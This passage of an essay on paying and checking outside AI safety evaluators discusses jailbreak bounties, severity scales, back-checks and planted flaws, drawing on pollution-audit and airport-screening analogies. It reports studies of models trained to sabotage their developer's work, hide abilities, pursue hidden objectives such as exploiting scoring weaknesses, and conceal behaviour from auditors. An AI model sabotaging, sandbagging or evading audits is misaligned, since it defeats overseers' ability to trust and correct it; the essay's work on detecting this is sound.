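The company also gains more from learning about a software flaw than an AI flaw, because it can usually fix the software quickly. Rethink Priorities expected AI safety bounties to be less successful than software bounties, partly because flaws in AI systems are harder to fix. It thought individual submissions would rarely make a system much safer, but that many submissions together could show which kinds of attack people find easiest. Bounties could also help companies find talented testers to hire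 for longer work.

### Cheap flaws and duplicates

A red-teamer paid per flaw has a reason to look for the flaws that pay best per hour. If each flaw earns $50,000 and a week of work costs $10,000, a flaw that takes one week to find brings a profit of $40,000, while one that takes 20 weeks brings a loss of $150,000. The buyer may get a long list of shallow flaws and nothing on the dangerous ones that take longer to find.

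In 2022, OpenAI ran a contest asking the public for examples of problems with ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes, each worth $500 in model use. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that the entries provided more examples of known problems but taught OpenAI's researchers nothing valuable. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and thought asking each entrant for several examples of one problem would have worked better.

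Companies can avoid paying for trivial flaws by setting a high bar, but they may then miss partial failures. Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic's first test aimed only at a universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on some of the questions would also expose a worrying gap. Anthropic now pays on a sliding scale, and OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success.

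Reliability requirements have a similar drawback. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate bounty for safety problems in its products, with rewards of up to $7,500 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that make someone's AI agent leak private data or do something harmful, but only if they work at least half the time. The threshold spares OpenAI from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten. Such an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, and a real attacker may be able to make that many.

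Duplicate reports create another problem if the buyer pays only the first person to report a flaw, because everyone else who finds it earns nothing. Suppose two equally good searchers work independently on the model in the example for 20 weeks each. If the flaw is there, the chance that at least one of them finds it rises from 86% to 98%, but each searcher's expected winnings fall by 43%. The buyer would have to raise the prize to keep both working.

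A duplicate report is useful to the buyer because it suggests the flaw is easy to find and therefore urgent to fix. But a red-teamer who expects no payment for a duplicate may not bother to report it.

### Who decides what counts as serious

The company that pays the bounty usually also decides whether a finding qualifies for it. Anthropic, for example, judges submissions at its "sole criteria and discretion". A large AI company has little to gain by judging unfairly when the prize is $35,000, and it would soon lose the bounty hunters' goodwill, but a prize of $3.7 million would give it a strong reason to call a flaw minor.

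Honest people can also disagree widely about severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release in June. The US government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor, because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It blocked the technique anyway, and noted that the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

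In another dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have bypassed its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. If a large prize had depended on either finding, someone independent would have had to settle the dispute.

Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can learn the technique. Reviewers may raise the final score but not lower it.

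A common scale would make bounties more predictable, but a jailbreak's score can depend on when it is assessed. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores 0, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. A bounty contract should therefore require the company to score a jailbreak as of the date it was submitted, so that the company can't reduce what it owes by delaying its decision.

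### What silence means

When nobody claims a bounty, the buyer learns very little, because the model may have no serious flaw or people may have thought the prize too small. Anthropic's public test of its filters in February 2025 lasted seven days, and for the first five nobody got through all eight questions. If Anthropic had ended the test after five days, the filters would have appeared to succeed.

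Fable 5 is a similar case. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic could say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. But the public had access to the model for only three days before Anthropic suspended it, although expert red-teamers kept testing it.

A company that hosts the model can partly make up for this by measuring how much people tried. Anthropic counted chats and estimated hours, which makes its results much more informative than a statement that nobody had won. But the logs don't record which ideas people considered and dropped. Bounty hunters also have no duty to cover every type of risk, so they may all attack the same weak point. A contract with an evaluator can at least require a test plan and a list of what the evaluator didn't get to.

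Outsiders learn even less, because both Anthropic and OpenAI require participants in their private programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants need its permission to reveal even flaws it has fixed. Secrecy helps keep dangerous techniques from attackers, but Rethink Priorities warned that it could also mean paying people to keep quiet about problems they would otherwise have made public.

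In the 20-week example, a clean report at the end leaves a 3% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose the buyer instead offers a bounty and receives no reports. If the buyer thinks it equally likely that somebody searched for 20 weeks or that nobody searched, the chance of a serious flaw is about 12%, not much better than the original 20%.

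## Can checking the evaluators restore effort?

A buyer could try to see more of the evaluator's work instead of rewriting the contract. It can read the evaluator's logs, require a minimum amount of work, hire someone else to repeat the test, or plant known flaws in the model and count how many the evaluator finds. Planting flaws comes closest to measuring what the buyer wants, but it is the hardest of these to set up.

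### Logs and transcripts

An activity log records which tests the evaluator ran, when, and with which tools, so it makes some gaps easy to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent extra tools for finding hidden behaviour in altered models. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of these tools, the agent never used it. An evaluator could truthfully list such a tool among its methods without having used it, and only the log would show this.

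Transcripts reveal more, but only if someone reads them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor then tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Individual transcripts contained clear sabotage and explicit statements of intent, but the auditor's overall reports missed two of the three saboteurs because the evidence was lost in summarising. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts judged all five models correctly within two hours.

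A buyer could use the same method to catch an evaluator that had relied on an automated summary. If 1% of the transcripts contained clear evidence, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one such transcript. Reading the most suspicious transcripts first would usually work better.

The buyer should get the logs from whoever hosts the model, because an evaluator can easily have an AI system write a convincing research diary afterwards. Evaluators can easily pad even genuine logs with pointless runs, and the logs can't reveal which attacks nobody thought to try.

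### Minimum-effort clauses

In the 20-week example, a clause requiring at least 20 person-weeks, enforced through the logs, would remove the $120,000 gain from stopping at week 8. The evaluator could still assign junior staff or work inattentively. Some evaluators would also treat the minimum as a target and stop there, even if something strange turned up in the last week.

The buyer also has to choose the right number of hours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at AISI in which three or four people examined five models. Two of the models were hiding some of their abilities and three were harmless. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one of the five correctly. The auditor at Anthropic got five out of five in two hours, largely because nobody had trained those saboteurs to hide. A 40-hour minimum would have been far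 too short for the AISI job and far too long for the Anthropic one, and a buyer with a new model doesn't know in advance which kind it has.

Requiring particular steps may work better than requiring hours. The AISI team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Its most useful technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and see whether its score jumped. This exposed one of the two models that were hiding abilities. The team didn't have time to try the technique on every model and task, and it classified only two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have exposed the other model too and cleared one of the harmless ones. A clause requiring that step for every model would have been useful, but the buyer couldn't have written it until somebody had discovered that the step worked.

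### Back-checks by a second evaluator

In a back-check, someone else tests the same thing again. Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat used random back-checks on pollution auditors, alongside other reforms. For an AI evaluation, a full back-check would cost about as much as the original test, but it would also find flaws. If the first evaluator stops at 8 weeks and reports nothing serious, the chance that a flaw remains is 10%. If a second evaluator then worked independently for 20 weeks and also reported nothing serious, that chance would fall to 1.5%.

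The same back-check does little to deter the first evaluator from stopping early. It exposes that evaluator only if the model has a serious flaw that the first evaluator missed and the second finds. This happens in 7.8% of jobs when the first evaluator works 8 weeks, and in 2.3% when it works 20. The buyer would need a penalty of about $2.2 million, nine times the contract price, to cancel the $120,000 gain from stopping early. If it back-checked only one job in ten, the penalty would have to be $22 million.

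*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, analyses how to write contracts that include a second inspection. In their model, a buyer gets a cheap first signal about the work, such as whether a program compiles, and can pay for a closer look, such as having a programmer read the code. The buyer announces in advance which signals will lead to an inspection and what it will pay after each result.

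An AI company following this approach would back-check mainly clean reports, because it can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it. But an evaluator that knew this could avoid the back-check by reporting a trivial flaw, so the company would also have to back-check some reports of minor flaws.

A buyer that inspects at random can inspect half as often, double the reward for passing and leave the supplier's incentive unchanged, while saving on inspections. Garbuz and colleagues prove that this model has no best contract in general, because the buyer can keep repeating this change, moving towards enormous payments that it almost never makes. One of their remedies is a rule that the buyer may never pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one.

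A holdback fits this rule. The buyer keeps part of the fee until the work passes a check, so the check can only reduce what the evaluator receives. But a holdback can't exceed the contract price, $240,000 in the example, so it could not provide a $2.2 million penalty. Holdbacks are better suited to checks that a careless evaluator fails often. For example, a second team could rerun a sample of the recorded tests. This would soon expose invented results, but not tests that the first evaluator never ran.

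The second evaluator may cut corners too, because an evaluator that agrees with a clean report without checking it will usually be right. The buyer can make this harder by hiding the first evaluator's conclusion. The buyer should also avoid hiring two evaluators with the same tools and background, since they are likely to miss the same things.

### How paying for planted flaws works

Back-checks struggle because real flaws are rare, but a buyer can decide how many flaws to plant. Yin and colleagues, who proved that paying for accuracy becomes ever more expensive as errors become rarer, propose planting errors as the solution. With probability *ρ*, the buyer replaces the AI's answer with one it knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus *b* if the person checking the answer corrects it. The checker can't tell which answers the buyer has changed, and chooses a level of effort *e* that satisfies

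*ρ* × *μ*(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *μ*(*b*) is how much the checker values the bonus, which is *b* for someone who doesn't mind risk. As before, *q*(*e*) is the chance of catching an error and *c*(*e*) is the cost of the effort. The AI's own error rate does not appear, so the incentive depends on how often the buyer plants errors and how much it pays, even if the AI is almost never wrong.

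In the simplest case, the chance of catching an error equals the effort *e*, effort costs the checker *e*²/2, and the checker doesn't mind risk. The checker's best choice of effort is then *ρb*, where *ρ* is the share of tasks with a planted error and *b* is the bonus for catching one. If the buyer plants an error in one task in ten and pays a bonus of 8 for each one caught, the checker catches 80% of errors, whether the AI is wrong once in five answers or once in 5,000. The buyer pays an average bonus of 0.64 per task.

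Time spent correcting a planted error produces no new information. For this simple case, Yin and colleagues show that a buyer who plants errors at a fixed rate does best by spending, on average, as much on bonuses as on flat pay.

They tested the method in simulations that used data from a US opinion survey and a study of proteins. To produce equally precise estimates, it needed about 80% less money than three other methods on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. It also beat them when the simulated workers responded to bonuses only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the buyer expected. But no real workers took part, so the size of the saving depends on people behaving roughly as the model assumes.

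An AI evaluator could use almost the same method with staff who check AI agents' notes on transcripts. A manager could mix false notes in with the others and pay reviewers for catching them.

### Ten planted flaws in the 20-week example

Planting flaws in the AI model itself would test the whole evaluation. Suppose the buyer gives the evaluator a copy of the model with ten added flaws, each as hard to find as a real one. It pays the full $240,000 if the evaluator finds at least seven of them, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the detection rate after *w* weeks, then

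chance of passing = Σ C(10, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 10

average profit = $240,000 × chance of passing − $10,000 × *w*

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws out of ten.

| Weeks worked | Detection rate | Chance of passing | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55% | 27% | −$16,000 |
| 12 | 70% | 65% | $35,000 |
| 15.4 | 79% | 85% | $51,000 |
| 20 | 86% | 96% | $31,000 |

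An evaluator would profit most by doing between 15 and 16 weeks of testing. This is a large improvement over an ordinary fixed price, under which an evaluator that cared only about money would do almost no testing. The evaluator still stops short of 20 weeks because the extra work would cost it $46,000 and raise its expected payment by only about $27,000.

The pass mark makes the scheme much cheaper than paying for each planted flaw separately. To get the same 15.4 weeks with separate payments, the buyer would have to offer about $47,000 per planted flaw and would pay about $370,000 on average, compared with about $205,000 with the pass mark.

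Raising the pass mark to eight would lead the evaluator to work nearly 19 weeks. But its average profit would fall to about $7,000, and it would have a one-in-five chance of spending $186,000 and getting nothing. Few small evaluators would accept that without a higher price.

The risk is smaller if the buyer reimburses the evaluator's costs and uses planted flaws only to reward care. In the earlier staffing example, the evaluator could gain $40,000 by sending juniors and using its senior team elsewhere. Over 20 weeks, the senior team would pass the planted-flaw test 96% of the time and the juniors 47%, so a bonus of about $80,000 for passing would cancel the gain. An award fee would have to be more than $200,000 to do the same, and a bounty on real flaws would have to be about $860,000.

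The evaluator earns the same payment whether it reports that the real model is safe or dangerous, as long as it finds enough of the planted flaws. Because it can't tell which flaws are planted, it would risk its payment by leaving out a real one to please the AI company. The buyer can check each reported flaw on the original model and remove the planted ones from the final report. A strict reader of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions might still object, so the contract should explicitly separate planted flaws from real ones.

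### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that finding one planted flaw doesn't make finding another any more likely, that the evaluator can't recognise planted flaws, and that they are as hard to find as real ones. It also assumes that the evaluator decides in advance how long to work. Each failure reduces the amount of testing:

| What goes wrong | Weeks worked | Chance of finding a real flaw |
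|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 | 79% |
| The planted flaws are so alike that the evaluator finds all ten or none | 8.8 | 58% |
| The evaluator finds planted flaws at twice the rate of real ones | 9.0 | 59% |
| The evaluator knows which findings count and stops at the seventh | 11 on average | 64% |
| The evaluator can pick out planted flaws immediately | Almost none | Close to zero |

Ten planted flaws that are all alike provide no more information than one. The buyer should therefore vary them, although real flaws may also be related to one another.

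The buyer can make it harder for an evaluator to stop at the seventh flaw by keeping the number of planted flaws and the pass mark secret. An independent organisation could hold a sealed record of both so the buyer couldn't change them afterwards.

Partial recognition of planted tasks does less damage. Yin and colleagues show that workers' incentive to check an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is that the task was planted. They simulated workers who underestimated this chance by 20%, and the method did somewhat worse but still beat the alternatives. The incentive to check ordinary tasks disappears only when workers recognise every planted one.

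The most natural-looking planted errors are real mistakes from the past. For example, an AI company could switch off its fix for an old jailbreak in the test copy of its model. This works only if the evaluator hasn't heard of that jailbreak.

An evaluator could also try to pass by reporting everything that looks odd. In the first stage of the AISI exercise, the team wrongly suspected all three harmless models and told the referee that only one model was fit for release, but that model was hiding its abilities. A buyer should therefore count only findings it can reproduce, or deduct money for false alarms.

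### Can anyone plant flaws in an AI model?

Researchers have planted flaws in AI models since at least 2025 to test auditing methods, though not to set anyone's pay. In an exercise at Anthropic that year, four human teams investigated a model with the hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in how it was scored. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same problem to AI agents instead. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Another agent, designed to search broadly, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

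Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of 56 altered models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Giving the agent the best extra tool raised this to 58%.

Results varied widely between behaviours. The basic agent noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of giving in to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the models were trained, averaging 51% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. In the payment example, a pass mark of seven out of ten would be easy to reach with one set of planted flaws and nearly impossible with another.

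The buyer therefore has to measure how hard its planted flaws are to find before it ties payment to them. AI agents are useful for this because they can start afresh on each attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each model with each set of tools. However, Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so their success rate is only a rough guide to a human team's.

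The planted flaw also has to work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 altered models from the AuditBench collection. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If a buyer's planted flaws failed at the same rate, about five of its ten would work, so even a perfect evaluator could not find seven.

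Better-made flaws may be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes planting racial, gender and age bias in medical AI models. An auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Among the models with gender bias, the auditing tools detected less in those that kept more of the original model's ability to chat. A buyer that planted flaws crudely might therefore overestimate how well an evaluator would find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the similar concern that a specific behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually.

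For now, the method probably suits tests of safeguards best, because the buyer can disable a protection and confirm that an attack gets through. Hidden motives are harder to plant convincingly. The buyer also has to keep making new flaws, because evaluators can study published altered models, such as those in AuditBench.

### What laboratories and airports have learned

Medical laboratories are also tested by outside bodies, which send them samples with known contents and check their results. Staff often know which samples are tests and could repeat the analysis or give it to their best technician, so US rules require them to treat these samples like patients' samples. In the 1980s, researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control sent 13 laboratories samples containing drugs, disguised as routine specimens from clinics. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reported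 high error rates at many of the laboratories and concluded that they took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Some forensic laboratories now use disguised tests too. The Houston Forensic Science Center, for example, mixes made-up cases into its analysts' normal work.

An AI evaluator that received a separate test model would be tempted to try harder than usual. The buyer would learn how well the evaluator could perform at its best, but not how well it performed on an ordinary job. Planted flaws therefore need to be in the model the evaluator is paid to examine.

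The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019), which oversees the US Department of Homeland Security, has run several rounds of secret tests at airports. According to Security Magazine, ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The Office of Inspector General told Congress that year that its results were consistent across eight airports, including some with private screeners. In a 2017 round, the failure rate was around 80%, according to an ABC source cited by Fortune (2017).

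Officials disputed how fair such tests were. John Pistole, then head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had earlier described testers as "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules in detail, as Good Morning America reported. An evaluator that missed planted flaws could also complain that the test was unfair, and the buyer would need evidence of how hard the flaws were to find to answer that complaint.

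TSA also tested its own screeners. GAO reported in 2016 that an independent contractor had repeated some of the tests and got lower pass rates, which indicated that TSA's figures overstated screeners' performance. A commentary by the Council on Foreign Relations argued that such tests should be independent of the organisation being tested.

Poor secrecy may have weakened some tests. GAO found in 2019 that some TSA testers had kept returning to the same airports, where screeners might recognise them. TSA also told each airport's security director and the local police before testing began. In 2016, one of TSA's testing offices began choosing airports at random, stopped testers from returning to an airport too soon and ran enough tests (280 in one case) to draw conclusions about the whole country.

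The airport tests were good at revealing missed threats, but they are weak evidence that testing improves performance. Screeners who fail must retrain, yet failure rates were still very high in 2017. The tests behind the 2015 and 2017 figures may also have differed in difficulty. Nobody appears to have tried paying AI evaluators for finding planted flaws, so the effect on their effort is unknown.

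Who plants the flaws would also matter, because an AI company could plant easy ones for an evaluator it liked and nearly impossible ones for an evaluator that had embarrassed it. An independent organisation would be a safer choice, provided the company gave it enough access to alter the model.

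## Does it matter who hires and pays the evaluator?

Planted flaws, back-checks and careful payment terms help only if the buyer wants to catch shallow testing, and an AI company may not. A serious flaw found before release can cause a long delay and extra engineering work, while a clean report lets the company go ahead with the release.

Suppose in the 20-week example that a missed flaw would cost the AI company $5 million in fines, repairs and lost customers, while finding it before release would cost $4 million in delay. Finding the flaw is then worth only $1 million to the company, so at $10,000 a week it would want about 7 weeks of testing. An insurer that had to pay the $5 million and lost nothing from a delay would want about 23 weeks. If the delay cost more than $5 million, the company would be better off not knowing about the flaw and would have no financial reason to punish an evaluator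 that had barely looked.

Some AI companies clearly want to find flaws, since they offer bounties for them. But even a company that usually welcomes findings may dread one the week before a launch. A regulator has a steadier interest in careful testing, because the public may blame it for whatever an evaluator misses. The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the inspected company hires the inspector comes from factories in western India.

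### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants in the state to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

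Audit fees were low enough to suggest that many auditors weren't doing the tests. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Visiting a typical textile plant three times, taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor that followed all the rules would therefore usually have lost money.

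In the 20-week example, the equivalent would be charging $120,000 for work that costs $200,000. A price that far below cost is one of the few signs of shallow testing an outsider could spot before the work begins.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants to enter the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

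- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests at an average plant and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
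- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The readings for airborne particles show how much the auditors had been inventing:

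| Share of readings just below the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of these auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%.

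Some of the invented figures made plants look dirtier than they were. The back-checks found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a borderline figure took less effort than properly measuring a very low one. An auditor who only wanted to please the client would have had no reason to overstate a plant's pollution. At least part of the problem was therefore that auditors were saving effort, which is also the main worry with AI evaluators.

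Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the law. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over the limit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on false readings, because capping the most extreme 1% of measurements roughly halves the estimated reduction, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those measurements were genuine.

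### What made the difference?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others to work. Auditors could have pocketed a higher fee if nobody checked their work. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of the tests.

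The researchers could partly isolate the effect of the accuracy pay because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants just as the new pay began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because something else might have changed at the same time. Back-checks may also have had an effect by themselves. When the researchers began checking plants outside the new system, auditors with a recently checked client there started to report more accurately.

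In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution when someone else had assigned and paid them. The difference therefore can't be explained simply by the new system attracting better auditors.

Auditors in the new system still worked for a fixed price, so they kept whatever they saved by skipping a test. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more than not doing it. The typical auditor could therefore have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. Most of the false readings disappeared anyway, which is good evidence that a fixed price need not lead to shallow work, provided that it covers the tests, the inspected company doesn't choose the inspector, and somebody checks the work. Reimbursing auditors' costs wasn't part of the experiment,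 so we can't tell from it whether that would have worked better.

Back-checks would be harder to use in AI evaluation. A second team can measure the same chimney for a small fee, and it will often catch a dishonest auditor because so many plants break the limits. Fully back-checking an AI evaluation costs about as much as the original test and seldom exposes an evaluator that stopped early. Buyers could instead check evaluators with planted flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theory in which the buyer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They regard back-checks as a good substitute where pollution already varies by chance.

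Random assignment would also need adapting. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but only a few evaluators may be able to test a model for biological risks. A new evaluator also has to learn how a company's systems work. For audits with high start-up costs like these, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years.

Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and the price is fixed. The plant still pays for the audit but can no longer choose its auditor.

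### Accountants and credit raters

In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every other audit market they knew of, the inspected party hired the inspector directly. Companies, for example, hire the accountants who audit their books and often keep them for years.

The hope of keeping a client can lead an auditor to bid below cost for the first job. Suppose an evaluator offers the first of several annual evaluations for $160,000, expecting to charge the usual $240,000 later. If it does all 20 weeks of testing, it loses $40,000, which it can recover from the next year's profit only if the company hires it again. The evaluator therefore has an especially strong incentive not to upset the client in its first report.

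The evaluator could avoid the loss by giving its staff a budget of 16 weeks. Staff who can't finish in time must then work unpaid, admit that they left something out, or sign off steps they haven't done. If they drop the last four weeks of testing, the detection rate falls from 86% to 80%. If they sign the checklist anyway, anyone who reviews the file later won't notice the missing tests unless they compare the checklist with the computing logs.

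The United States has tried to supervise auditors without changing who pays them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies under an independent body that decides who may do the audits and can investigate and fine auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Later rules focused on other services auditors sell to their clients.

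These reforms weren't enough, according to Brundage and colleagues, who write that financial auditing had turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. The new body had been working for several years by then. They still want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The accounting experience suggests that such a body would need to examine the audits themselves closely, because the companies paying for them may be content with less thorough ones.

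Credit ratings allow a closer comparison, because most rating agencies charge the company that issues a bond but some charge investors. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by issuers probably had more business at stake. Different methods could explain a gap, but it's hard to see why they would make it grow with the fees at risk.

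Griffin and Tang found a similar pattern inside a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An evaluation company could likewise have good testers and still issue a poor report if the people who manage the client relationship decide its conclusions.

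In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment because it dislikes a rating. Bans on contingent pay for AI evaluators, such as the one in California's new law, help in the same way. But under either arrangement, a disappointed client can still choose someone else next time.

### When does a good reputation pay?

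An evaluator that depends on repeat business will try to build the reputation its clients want. A regulator choosing an evaluator would probably want one known for finding flaws, while an AI company might want one known for speed and tact.

Some companies may still want a strict evaluator. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 auditors whom plants in Gujarat had hired themselves. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were about right. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th. With so few auditors, this difference could be due to chance. The more accurate auditor's clients also faced 22% fewer costly penalties.

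The researchers' preferred explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide. This worked because the regulator, according to its head, could tell the good auditors from the bad. Even so, false reports were widespread in the market, so honest auditors had found a niche without driving out the dishonest ones.

An AI company with a safe model might pay extra for a careful evaluator, but only if a regulator, insurer or large customer trusted that evaluator's clean reports more. It takes outsiders a very long time to tell careful evaluators from hasty ones by their findings alone. Until outsiders have a quicker method, such as testing whether evaluators find flaws planted on purpose, evaluators may build their reputations on well-written reports and famous clients.

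### How far can a mission protect an evaluator?

METR is the clearest test case for whether an evaluator's mission can replace financial incentives, because it takes no fee from the companies it assesses. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it went back to OpenAI's offices twice to fill gaps in its evidence, though it earned nothing by doing so.

METR says its need for good relationships with AI companies affected some judgement calls when it wrote up the results. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, METR corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these changes may have improved the report. Still, this one case suggests that an evaluator's mission may protect its search for flaws better than it protects the wording of its findings.

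According to Brundage and colleagues, companies take part in most evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator that embarrasses one may lose access to its next model. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need a company's fee, but it still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

Even a frank report may change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had not publicly described a specific and proportionate fix that it credited to the evaluation. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. The paper also tracked the influence of 211 adverse findings on policy, and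 only one led to binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Public criticism of the evaluators grew in the second half of 2026, as AI companies started to give them a larger role. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence.

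One complaint concerns evaluators' donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust inspectors with similar links to the oil or tobacco companies they inspect.

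Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have given their shares to charity and that former employees have sold theirs. That reply is reasonable for individuals, but Bak-Coleman objects to the structure. Part of an evaluator's job is to give the public a reason to trust a safety claim, and even an honest evaluator fails at that if the public doesn't trust it.

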